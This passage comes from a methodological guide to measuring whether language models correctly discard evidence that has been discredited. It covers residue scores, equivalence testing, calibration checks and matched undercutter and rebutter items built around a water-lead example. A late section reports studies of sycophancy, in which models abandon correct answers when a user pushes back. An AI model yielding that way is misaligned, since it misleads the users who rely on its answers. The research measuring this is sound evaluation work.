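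A tester should therefore show the whole distribution of residues and the share of items with each label. The average absolute residue is also useful, but it will never be exactly zero, since models give slightly different answers to the same question. Jhang found a gap of roughly 10 percentage points between repeated answers in two small models. Around 0.30, a gap that size is about half a nat, which exceeds the 0.3-nat margin. With such a model, the tester should average several runs per item before applying the labels, or many apparent overcorrections will be noise.

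### How can a test show that a model has returned?

If a model's average residue doesn't differ significantly from zero, the model hasn't necessarily returned to its prior, because a small or noisy test may miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect as a common mistake, and recommends testing directly whether the effect is too small to matter.

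The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The tester first fixes a margin, here 0.3 nats, then tests whether the data rule out an average residue of +0.3 or more and whether they rule out one of −0.3 or less. If the data rule out both, the tester concludes that the average lies within the margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

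Here are two imaginary tests, in both of which the residues have a standard deviation of 0.9 nats.

| Items | Average residue | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Shown to be within 0.3 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.40 | −0.17 to 0.97 | No | −0.07 to 0.87 | No |
| 300 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | Yes | 0.03 to 0.21 | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would misrepresent both sets of results. The first is compatible with a full return, but also with a model that keeps almost half of the reading's weight. The second shows that the model keeps some of the weight, but too little to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, produced results of the second kind. Four models scored differently in the two languages, but the differences were less than five percentage points, within the ten-point margin. The paper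 describes these results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model will pass if the margin is wide enough. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

No single margin is right for every test, but a tester can give reasons for choosing one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100 to compare scores for the same passages under two conditions. The paper justifies this margin as about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and small compared with the usual variation between human raters, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. In a test of undercutting, a tester could base the margin on how coarsely the model rounds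 its answers, or on how much leftover support would change a decision.

Another option is to report the narrowest margin the data support, so that readers can apply their own standard. In the imaginary test with 300 items it would be 0.21 nats, and in the one with 12 items it would be 0.87. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this margin in a study of what models can report about their own computation. The study had more than 11,000 trials, enough for even a trivial effect to count as significant.

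With residues as variable as those in the table, about 80 items give an 80% chance of showing that the average is within 0.3 nats of zero, if the true average is zero. Halving the margin to 0.15 nats quadruples the number to about 310. Asking about the same item ten times doesn't count as ten items, because the answers tend to share the same error. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related trials when it calculates its intervals.

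TOST either shows a return or fails to, and the failures include both models that still rely on the evidence and models that overcorrect. Isager and Fitzgerald describe an extension, three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the margin. For residues, those results would mean overcorrection, return and incomplete return, respectively. If the data cannot distinguish between them, the result is inconclusive. Huang and Zhang similarly call an effect "unresolved", rather than absent, if its interval includes zero.

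None of these tests on the average can detect shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. With 300 items, the model that ended half the time at 0.60 and half at 0.10 would have a 90% interval from about −0.17 to 0.07 nats. It would easily pass the equivalence test without returning to the prior on any item. A claim that a model returns reliably therefore needs a second standard, also fixed beforehand, such as a return on at least 90% of items and reversals on no more than 2%.

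### A scoring procedure

1. Before testing, fix the margin, the cut-offs for affirming and denying, the smallest effect of the evidence that will count, and the share of items on which the model must return.
2. Choose items with a full undercutter and a baseline near 0.50, and word each question both ways.
3. Use a first set of runs to leave out items on which the evidence has too little effect, and report how many there were.
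4. In fresh runs, read the model's probability several times after the evidence, after the evidence and undercutter, and after the undercutter alone. Average the repeats, then convert to log-odds.
5. Calculate each item's residue and give it one of the five labels.
6. Report the distribution of residues, the share of items with each label, the pooled return fraction with its interval, and the average error in percentage points.
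7. Test whether the average residue is below, within or above the margin, treating each item and not each run as the unit.

Every score in this procedure depends on the baseline, L(D), so an error in it shifts all of them. If a model's true baseline is 0.30 but the tester records 0.50, a model that has returned exactly to 0.30 will have a residue of −0.85 nats and count as having overcorrected.

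## Which baselines and calibration checks does the score need?

The residue compares a model's answers to two texts, one with the evidence and the undercutter and one with the undercutter alone. The texts also differ in length, layout and how often they mention test results, and any of these differences could change the answer. A tester needs more versions of the text to find out how much of the residue comes from the discredited evidence.

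Every version of the lead test can start with the same background (the district's contamination rate and the instrument's usual accuracy) and end by asking about sample 14.

| Version | Text after the background | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | None | 0.30 |
| Undercutter only | "On 4 March the instrument printed readings at random." | 0.30 |
| Evidence only | "On 4 March the instrument read positive for sample 14." | 0.79 |
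| Evidence, then undercutter | Both sentences | 0.30 |
| Undercutter, then evidence | The same sentences in reverse | 0.30 |
| Evidence, then neutral sentence | The evidence, then "On 4 March the instrument printed readings in blue." | 0.79 |
| Another sample | "On 4 March the instrument read positive for sample 22", then the undercutter | 0.30 |

The first two versions show whether the undercutter affects the model's answer when there is no evidence to undercut. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how often five models made the less cautious choice in a set of tasks, and how far an added instruction weakened the influence of other material in the context. One kind of material made the models more cautious, and the instruction reduced that effect by 5.23 percentage points. But the instruction alone made the models 8.46 points more cautious, so adding it to the material made them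 3.23 points more cautious overall. Without the instruction-only version, the instruction would have seemed to strengthen the material's influence.

The neutral sentence shows whether any extra text would have lowered the model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo science questions with passages that belonged to other questions, and its average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%. Suppose a model's confidence in the lead test falls from 0.79 to 0.60 after the undercutter, and from 0.79 to 0.62 after the neutral sentence about blue readings. Only about 0.08 of the 0.94 nats lost after the undercutter would then be due to the undercutter's content.

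Some models may not need this correction. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator. Adding neutral evidence did not change its estimates, and repeating earlier evidence changed them by only 0.7 points on average.

The neutral sentence should also match the undercutter's layout. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records increased the models' preference for the side the evidence supported by 10 to 33 points. The effect was in the same direction when the researchers also matched the number of slots, the headings and the length in tokens. So if the undercutter arrives as a separate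 document, the neutral sentence should as well.

The version about sample 22 separates exposure to words from reliance on evidence. The word "positive" might raise a model's answer even when it describes another sample. If the model gives sample 14 a probability of 0.40 both in this version and after sample 14's own reading is undercut, the residue of 0.44 nats probably comes from exposure. Ding's control, which puts a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting, works the same way. The background must state the district's rate, because otherwise a positive result for sample 22 could be real evidence that lead is common there.

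### Order and fresh calls

Bayes' rule gives the same credence whichever of the two sentences comes first, but models are often sensitive to order. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models given the same balanced set of documents stayed closer to their prior belief when the supporting documents came first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests for a similar bias by placing one finding in each of four positions and comparing the model's belief when the finding comes first with its average belief across the other three positions.

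Running both orders can also help explain a failure. A model that ends at 0.30 when the undercutter comes first, but at 0.60 when it comes last, can evidently discount a random reading but has difficulty doing so once it has processed the reading. If it ends at 0.60 in both orders, it may not be interpreting the undercutter correctly at all. The tester should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

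Fresh calls matter because a model's earlier answers can pull later ones towards them. Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B different previous risk estimates alongside the same current patient data. Raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points on average, or about 3 points for every 10. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since a previous estimate can carry information about the patient's earlier condition. But at that rate, a model that saw its own earlier answer of 79% instead of 30% would answer about 15 points too high after the undercutter, which would add about 0.65 nats to the residue.

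### An undercutter that makes sense by itself

The undercutter-only version needs a sentence that makes sense without the evidence. "It was printing at random" fails because "it" refers to nothing. "That reading was random" fails too, because it implies that the instrument tested the sample.

"The positive reading for sample 14 was random" is worse because it contains the evidence. Suppose a model discards only half the weight of any discredited reading. It will answer 0.56 whether it sees the evidence and this undercutter or the undercutter alone, so its residue will be zero, as if it had returned fully. The claim-only version would reveal the problem because the answer there is 0.30.

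The undercutter should therefore describe the source's fault and when it occurred, without stating the result, which belongs in the evidence sentence. A date can link the two sentences, as in the table. For the bridge in the news story, the undercutter could be "The site was publishing dummy articles all morning", but not "The report that the bridge has closed was a dummy article".

Retractions of a particular statement are harder to handle because they usually have to repeat the statement, which puts the evidence into the baseline. The tester can attribute the fault to the source instead of the statement, or use the model's answer to the claim alone as the baseline. The claim-only answer is a fair baseline only if the retraction doesn't bear on the claim in some other way.

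### Calibrated credences and calibrated movement

A model's credences are calibrated if claims it gives 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other figures. Its movements are calibrated if each new piece of information changes its log-odds by the right amount. A model that gives every sample in the district 0.30, whatever the tests show, has calibrated credences, but they never move. If a model starts at 0.60 instead of 0.30, then rises by 2.20 nats after the reading and falls by 2.20 nats after the undercutter, its movements are calibrated but its credences are all too high.

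The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common score for a model's credences. The tester groups claims by the probability the model gave them, then finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of claims that were true. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to ten claims, seven of which are true, and 0.30 to ten others, three of which are true. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

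The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A claim given a probability of 0.80 adds 0.04 to the sum if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. The average over all 20 claims is 0.215. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. A model that answered 0.50 every time would have a perfect ECE of 0, because ten of the 20 claims are true, but a worse Brier score of 0.25.

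A model can do well on both ECE and Brier score and still ignore every undercutter. Suppose 1,000 samples test positive for lead, 50 of them on a day when the instrument was printing results at random. A model that ignores the undercutter gives every sample a credence of 0.79. About 769 contain lead, so its ECE is only 0.025. Its Brier score is 0.178, compared with 0.166 for a model that gives every sample the correct credence. But its return fraction is zero on all 50 undercut readings.

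Scoring the 50 samples separately would reveal the failure, because only about 15 of them contain lead. But separate scoring would not help with textbook claims, which remain true after the tester discredits the model's source for them, so a model that did not lower its confidence would appear well calibrated.

Kim and colleagues showed that worthless reasons can improve a calibration score. They gave models science questions along with several kinds of passages, including some that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, such as a guess or a vague memory.

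| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | Accuracy | ECE | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Original evidence | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Right answer, bad reasoning | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Evidence for another question | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Conflicting evidence | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

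Both models had their lowest calibration error with the badly reasoned passages. The models answered more questions correctly than with no passage, while their confidence stayed about the same or fell slightly. Their calibration improved because the passages always gave the right answer, not because the models judged the reasoning well.

These models are old, and Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whichever answer the model chose, which could change from one passage to another. A test of undercutting has to measure confidence in the same claim throughout. Their three methods of measuring confidence also gave different results. Badly reasoned passages raised confidence slightly when it was measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling, but not when the model stated a figure. A tester should therefore use the same method for every version.

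A model's overall score can also stay almost the same when the way it updates changes. When Zeng and Zhang let Qwen3-8B see its own previous assessments, its Brier score rose only from 0.281 to 0.284. But among estimates that had a previous assessment, seeing it increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.

### What recalibration changes

If a model is overconfident in a regular way, a tester can correct its answers before scoring them. A simple correction multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

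L′ = aL + b, with a greater than 0

Suppose the tester applies the same a and b to every version of the text. The residue becomes

[aL(E,D) + b] − [aL(D) + b] = a × [L(E,D) − L(D)]

and the return fraction becomes

a[L(E) − L(E,D)] / a[L(E) − L(D)] = [L(E) − L(E,D)] / [L(E) − L(D)]

The return fraction stays the same because b cancels in every difference and a cancels in the ratio. The residue is multiplied by a, and it keeps its sign because a is positive.

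However, the verdict can change because it depends on fixed cut-offs. Here is a model that falls to 0.15 after the undercutter, shown before and after a correction with a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| | Original probability | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Undercutter only | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| Evidence and undercutter | 0.15 | −1.73 | −0.87 | 0.30 |
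| Residue | | −0.89 | −0.44 | |
| Return fraction | | 1.40 | 1.40 | |

With a cut-off of 0.25 for denying a claim, the model counts as having reversed without the correction, but only as having overcorrected with it. A residue of −0.5 nats would have shrunk to −0.25, within the 0.3-nat margin, so the model would have counted as having returned. A tester should therefore set the correction, margin and cut-offs before seeing the results, preferably using separate claims whose truth is known.

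Temperature has the same effect as this kind of correction when a model chooses directly between "Yes" and "No". The return fraction should therefore be the same at every temperature, but the residue will change.

The proof assumes that nothing else alters the numbers. Clipping, which replaces extreme probabilities with less extreme ones, breaks that assumption. Suppose a model's log-odds are 7 after the evidence, 0 at baseline and 2 after the undercutter. Its return fraction is 5/7, or 0.71. If the tester caps probabilities at 99%, the 7 becomes 4.6 and the return fraction drops to 0.57. If the tester first halves the log-odds, none reaches the cap and the return fraction stays at 0.71.

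Rounding usually causes less error, except near 0% and 100%. Rounding the corrected probabilities in the table to the nearest 5% would change the return fraction from 1.40 to 1.43.

The result also fails if different versions need different corrections. Suppose a model halves its log-odds whenever a text mentions a faulty instrument. If it should end at 0.60, its return fraction would be 0.65 instead of 0.43. The tester can't correct this by using the same a and b for every version.

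A curved correction is also unsafe, even if the tester applies it equally to every version. If it keeps the answers in order, it preserves the sign of the residue but can change the return fraction. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a step function, so it can give two different answers the same corrected value and erase a real residue.

### Checking movement against Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' belief updates matched what their own probabilities implied. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

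For each pair of possibilities, such as Austen and Shakespeare, the researchers calculated an expected and an observed update. The expected update is the logarithm of P(evidence|Austen)/P(evidence|Shakespeare), using the probabilities the model gives to the words of the evidence. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of Austen over Shakespeare when the evidence is added to the text. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two updates. They calculated it over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and conversation.

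Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between BCC and the logarithm of model size. But Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters, from families such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, so the trend may not extend to today's much larger chat models.

All the models also moved less than expected. The ten models whose slopes the paper lists moved between 0.30 and 0.48 nats for each nat expected. At a slope of 0.48, the positive lead reading would raise credence from 0.30 to only 0.55. The researchers suspect that the shortfall is partly because their evidence sentences were much less probable than the names, so it may not apply to other kinds of evidence.

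A correlation doesn't show this shortfall, because it ignores constant factors. A model whose updates were always a tenth of the right size could have a perfect BCC. The return fraction doesn't show it either, because a model can give the reading too little weight and then remove all of that weight.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models to state four probabilities for a claim X and evidence E: the prior P(X), the likelihoods P(E|X) and P(E|not-X), and the posterior P(X|E). It then used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior implied by the first three and compared it with the one the model had stated. The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

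The typical gap, measured as root mean squared error, ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Unlike Imran and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues found little relation between a model's size and its consistency. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different kinds of model, ways of measuring confidence and scores.

Atwell and colleagues also recalibrated some models' priors against known outcomes. They then shifted each item's posterior log-odds by the same amount as its prior log-odds, since correcting the prior alone would have made the two inconsistent. This shift is the formula aL + b with a = 1 and a separate b for each item. In an undercutting test, it would not change the residue or the return fraction, as long as the tester applied it to the baseline too.

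Another of their controls changed who held an opinion. Llama 3.2 1B moved 1.16 nats further towards the opinion when it was the user's instead of a third party's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.07 nats further. If a user delivers the undercutter by saying "I've found out that the instrument was faulty", a model may lower its answer partly to agree with the user. The tester can avoid this by stating the fault impersonally in every version.

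Asking for likelihoods can change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o's median posterior was 100% or 95%, depending on whether the likelihood question came before or after the prior and posterior questions. These questions therefore also need separate calls.

Even a coherent model may be wrong, because its likelihoods may be wrong. Suppose a model believes that an instrument printing at random would read positive for 10% of samples with lead and 40% of samples without it. The Bayes factor of a positive reading is then 1/4, and Bayes' rule lowers the model's probability of lead from 0.30 to about 0.10. Its answers are consistent with one another, but it has reversed its judgement after an undercutter. Asking for the likelihoods is still useful, because it shows that the model misunderstood the undercutter rather than miscalculated.

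### When the correct answer is known exactly

In a synthetic task, the experimenter sets the likelihoods, so a program can calculate the correct credence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used this approach in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* to study overlapping reports. Each problem has a yes/no fact with a stated prior and two sources that each make three reports. Each report is right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source range from independent to exact copies, and the prompt states how closely they are related.

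If three reports are copies, the second and third add no evidence, as in redundant defeat. But Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies from one source 2.9 times the weight of a single report. Telling the model to count each source once, the usual remedy, is correct for copies but discards good evidence if the reports are independent.

With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost always within 0.001 of the correct answer before this instruction. They then followed it on all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044. GPT-6 Luna, whose answers had been too close to the prior, followed the instruction on only 165 problems, yet its error fell by 0.014.

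A model can therefore obey an instruction to discount evidence without reaching the right credence. When the lead instrument printed at random for half of the day's samples, the correct credence was 0.50. A model told to disregard faulty instruments might go back to 0.30, which would follow the instruction perfectly but withdraw too much support.

Exact answers also make errors easier to measure. Shao and colleagues show that if the correct credence is c and the model answers q, the expected Brier score is

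c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome, and only the second is the model's error. At a correct credence of 0.30, the first term is 0.21, so a model that answers 0.10 has an expected score of 0.25 and one that answers 0.60 has an expected score of 0.30. A tester who knew only which samples contained lead would need many samples to detect the difference, but one who knows the correct credence can calculate the errors of 0.04 and 0.09 directly.

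A synthetic task may show only that a model can do the calculation when it has all the numbers. On a subset of 998 problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with verbal descriptions. With the exact figures, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had come within 0.001 of the exact answer on all 998 problems. With the descriptions, they did so on only 319 and 435, respectively. The misses are not necessarily errors, because the descriptions did not give the models enough information to calculate the exact answer.

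The answer format also mattered. When the researchers told Haiku 5.5 not to show reasoning, the number of problems on which it came within 0.001 fell from 375 to 75. The runs were also done at different times, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is another reason to allow the same amount of reasoning in every version, since a difference in arithmetic could otherwise look like a failure to withdraw support.

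## How do matched rebutting items expose overcorrection?

A model that went back to 0.30 whenever a message challenged the positive reading would handle every undercutter in the lead test correctly. But it would make a serious mistake if it also went back to 0.30 after a much better laboratory had found no lead. A test therefore needs rebutters to catch this mistake and undercutters to catch the opposite one, in which a model takes the news that the readings were random as a sign of clean water. The two kinds of message should differ as little as possible except in how they bear on the claim.

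### One complete item set

Every version of the item starts with the same background. In this district, 12 of every 40 water samples contain lead. The first laboratory's instrument is right 90% of the time and the second laboratory's is right 99% of the time, whether or not the sample contains lead. The two instruments make errors independently, and the district's auditor reports accurately.

The claim is "Sample 14 contains lead." The evidence is "On 4 March the first laboratory's instrument read positive for sample 14." One of four messages then follows.

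| Message | Text | Correct credence after the reading | Correct credence without the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutter | "The auditor reports that on 4 March the first laboratory's instrument printed its readings at random." | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rebutter | "The auditor reports that on 5 March the second laboratory's instrument read negative for sample 14." | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Neutral sentence | "The auditor reports that on 4 March the first laboratory's instrument printed its readings in blue." | 0.79 | 0.30 |
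| Irrelevant bad news | "The auditor reports that on 4 March the first laboratory's receptionist received a fine for parking." | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Each message is 16 words long, so a difference between them can't come from the amount of added text. (The tester should check the token counts too, since models read tokens.)

The auditor delivers all four because models respond differently to the same information from different sources. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a reference note after they answered a question wrongly. When the note was presented as the user's own opinion, the models corrected their answers 7 to 15 percentage points less often on average. If a laboratory reported the rebutter and a user reported the undercutter, a similar effect of the source could be mistaken for a difference between the two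 types of defeater.

All four messages also come in the same place, immediately after the reading. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, moving a finding from first place to a later one changed its average effect by at most 0.23 nats in any of seven models. That is small compared with the reading's 2.20 nats, but close to the 0.3-nat margin for counting a model as having returned.

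Tone is harder to match. "Printed its readings at random" is bad news about the laboratory, and a model might lower its answer after any bad news. The sentence about the parking fine tests for this. If a model's answer falls from 0.79 to 0.60 after that sentence but stays at 0.79 after the sentence about blue readings, the model is reacting to tone, and tone may also explain some of the drop after the undercutter.

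Some models are very sensitive to negative wording. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations about invented objects, adding one fact at a time. In one condition, they added a negative-sounding fact after the hypothesis had already failed, when the fact had no further effect on it. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, classified 83.9% of these facts as weakening the hypothesis. In a test without irrelevant negative facts, this habit could look like an understanding of defeat.

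A model might also be biased towards unwelcome claims. It could then give too high a probability to there being lead in the water after any bad news, which would hide an overcorrection. Adding claims that people would like to be true, such as "This batch of vaccine is still potent", guards against this.

### Why is equal strength not enough?

If the rebutter were exactly as strong as the original reading, such as a negative result from a second 90% laboratory, it would take credence back to 0.30, just as the undercutter does.

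A model that ended at 0.30 after both messages might have interpreted each one correctly, or it might lower its estimate whenever something challenges a reading. It might even have treated the undercutter as a negative result from an equally good laboratory, a faulty inference that happens to give the correct number.

A stronger rebutter separates the two answers. At 99% accuracy, a negative result divides the odds by 99 and lowers credence from 0.79 to about 0.04, which a model that rounds its answers might report as zero. In a district where half the samples contain lead, the undercutter should leave credence at 0.50 and the stronger rebutter should leave it at 0.08, which is less likely to be rounded to zero.

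Showing each message without the reading works even when the strengths are equal. The undercutter alone should leave credence at 0.30, because there is nothing for it to undercut, while a negative result from the 90% laboratory should lower it to about 0.05. This adds little work, since the tester already needs the undercutter-only answer to calculate the residue.

The tester can also reverse the polarity of the evidence. Suppose the first laboratory's instrument reads negative for sample 14, so that credence falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The undercutter should now raise it back to 0.30. A negative result from the second laboratory should still lower it, to about 0.005 if the two instruments are equally accurate. (In this version the second result agrees with the reading and so doesn't rebut it, but it is still evidence against lead.)

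Reversed items are especially useful because the two messages should move credence in opposite directions, so the tester can see whether a model has confused them without knowing exactly how much weight it gives each one. They are also a strong check on whether the model is reacting to tone, because the undercutter has exactly the same wording as before but should now raise the answer. A model that lowers its answer after any bad news will move it in the wrong direction.

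To keep these answers away from zero, the tester could use a district where 70% of samples contain lead. A negative reading would lower credence from 0.70 to 0.21. From there, the undercutter should return it to 0.70, while a second negative reading of the same quality, given instead of the undercutter, should lower it to 0.03.

### Equal and opposite findings in biology

Items of equal strength are still useful for checking whether a model combines evidence consistently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests this with real biological data. A model reads experimental results and gives the probability that a hypothesis is true, for instance that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line.

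The researchers took the clearest supporting result for each hypothesis and built a matching result that refuted the hypothesis. For drug experiments, they reversed the signs of the measured change and its test statistic but kept the same p-value. For experiments that disable a gene to see whether cells need it, they reversed the sign of the effect on growth and adjusted the accompanying probability to fit. They left out a third domain, genetic association studies, because its catalogue doesn't record failures to find an association.

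Each model saw the supporting result alone, the refuting result alone, and both together. The researchers showed the pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then measured how far the model departed from simple addition:

departure = | weight of both − (weight of supporting result + weight of refuting result) |

All three weights come from the model's own answers, so the two results don't have to carry equal weight for that model. This matters because opposite results can differ in weight even when they come from identical instruments. Suppose an instrument for detecting lead reads positive for 90% of samples with lead and 30% of samples without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of lead by three, but a negative result from an identical instrument divides them by seven.

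Across 256 hypotheses in each of two domains, GPT-5.6 Sol departed from addition by an average of 0.06 nats and Claude Opus 5 by 0.36. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, departed by 1.74 nats when it answered immediately and by 0.66 when it reasoned first. Accurate forecasts did not guarantee consistency, since a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained as a classifier made the most accurate forecasts in the study but departed by 0.96 nats.

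There were no undercutters in this experiment, but the same calculation can detect undercutting if the tester keeps the sign:

interaction = weight of both − weight of reading alone − weight of message alone

In the lead test, the positive reading has a weight of 2.20 nats and the 99% laboratory's negative has a weight of −4.60. Together they should move credence by −2.40, the sum of their weights, so the interaction is zero. The undercutter has no weight alone but should cancel the reading completely, so the interaction is 0 − 2.20 − 0, or −2.20. A model that only adds the weights of separate items will therefore handle rebutters correctly but not undercutters.

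The rebutter also helps a tester judge how much of the interaction to trust. Qwen3's average absolute departure of 1.74 nats for ordinary conflicting results is nearly as large in magnitude as the −2.20 that a full undercutter should produce. Part of that departure is probably noise, since averaging absolute values doesn't cancel it. Even so, a tester who ran only undercutters on such a model could mistake its general inconsistency for a response to undercutting.

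In the biology test, the refuting result matches the supporting one in every detail except the outcome, so the pair resembles two opposite reports of the same experiment. This limits the comparison, because a careful reader might suspect a recording error and discount both. Credence would then return to its starting point, just as it would with balanced evidence. This interpretation is less likely in the lead test, where the two readings come from different laboratories on different days.

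### What would each policy do?

The table gives the answers that five simple policies would produce, starting from 0.30 and using the 99% laboratory for the second result.

| Policy | Positive, then undercutter | Positive, then second lab's negative | Undercutter alone | Second lab's negative alone | Negative, then undercutter | Negative, then second lab's negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
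| Discriminates correctly | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.30 | Below 0.001 |
| Treats every defeater as a rebutter | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Reverses any reading from a faulty source | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.79 | Below 0.001 |
| Always retreats to the prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ignores defeaters | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

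The model that always retreats to the prior would get a perfect score on a test made only of undercutters, since it gets 0.30 in all three undercutter columns, and the model that treats every defeater as a rebutter would do the same on a test made only of rebutters. Yes/no answers would hardly distinguish the models, because after a positive reading and either message, every model in the table answers "no" except the one that ignores defeaters.

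Overcorrection has two rows because a model can overcorrect in two ways. It might treat the fault as separate evidence that the water is clean, or it might invert the reading, as if "random" meant "the wrong way round". After a positive reading and an undercutter, the two models give almost the same answer, 0.04 and 0.05. The reversed items distinguish them easily, because the first model's answer drops almost to zero and the second's rises to 0.79.

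A tester who used only the residue would miss a model that treats the fault as a finding that the water is clean. This model answers 0.004 after the undercutter alone, which is the baseline, and 0.04 after the reading and the undercutter. The residue of 2.20 nats suggests that the model has kept the reading's full support. In a sense it has, because it added a large negative weight without removing the positive one. The tester can find the error by comparing the undercutter-only answer with the answer to the claim alone, since both should be 0.30.

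Rebutters also help separate overcorrection from a general tendency to overreact. Every model tested in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* made larger updates on average than the outcomes justified, although one trained model's excess was within the margin of error. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its updates were about eight times too large.

Suppose a model doubles the weight of all evidence in the lead test. Its probability will rise to 0.97 after the positive reading and fall to about 0.004 after the rebutter, but a full undercutter should still bring it back to 0.30. If the probability falls well below 0.30 after the undercutter, exaggerating the weight of evidence can't be the whole explanation.

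### A trade-off in training against sycophancy

Researchers who train models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, have run into a similar problem. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it, but a tester who measures only how often a model gives in to pressure will reward one that never changes its answer.

Ma and colleagues measured two ways a model changes its answers. When a model had answered correctly, they said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and asked whether it was sure. The share of correct answers it then abandoned was its rate of unsupported yielding. When it had answered wrongly, they showed it a relevant reference note. The share of wrong answers it then corrected was its rate of rational updating.

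They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some training taught a model to keep correct answers under pressure, some taught it to accept good evidence, and some taught both. These are four of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| What the training taught | Questions | Change in unsupported yielding | Change in rational updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 |
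| Resist pressure | PopQA (obscure people and things) | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Accept evidence | AQuA (numerical problems) | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Both | EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 |

In the fact-checking result in the first row, the model had become much worse at correcting its mistakes, but the result would look like a success in a test of pressure alone. After training to resist pressure, three of the four models gave way less often on all four sets of questions, but each became less able to update on three of those sets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, seldom gave way to begin with, and the training made it give way more often.

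The PopQA result and the joint training on EX-FEVER show that the trade-off can be avoided. Doing so may still be hard, because Ma and colleagues found that the parts of the network behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially. When they tried to adjust one behaviour without the other, they got only modest gains, which varied between models.

Their two messages correspond to different parts of the lead test. A user's bare disagreement offers no evidence, much like the parking fine, whereas the reference note is direct evidence against the model's answer, like the rebutter. None of the messages was an undercutter, and the researchers counted changed answers rather than measuring credence, so the study doesn't show how training against overcorrection would turn out. It is still a reason to test any such training with rebutters as well, since a model could learn to stop at the prior by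 learning to disregard contrary evidence.

### Where could more items come from?

A tester needs many items besides water samples, and several datasets contain suitable material. None supplies the whole matched set.

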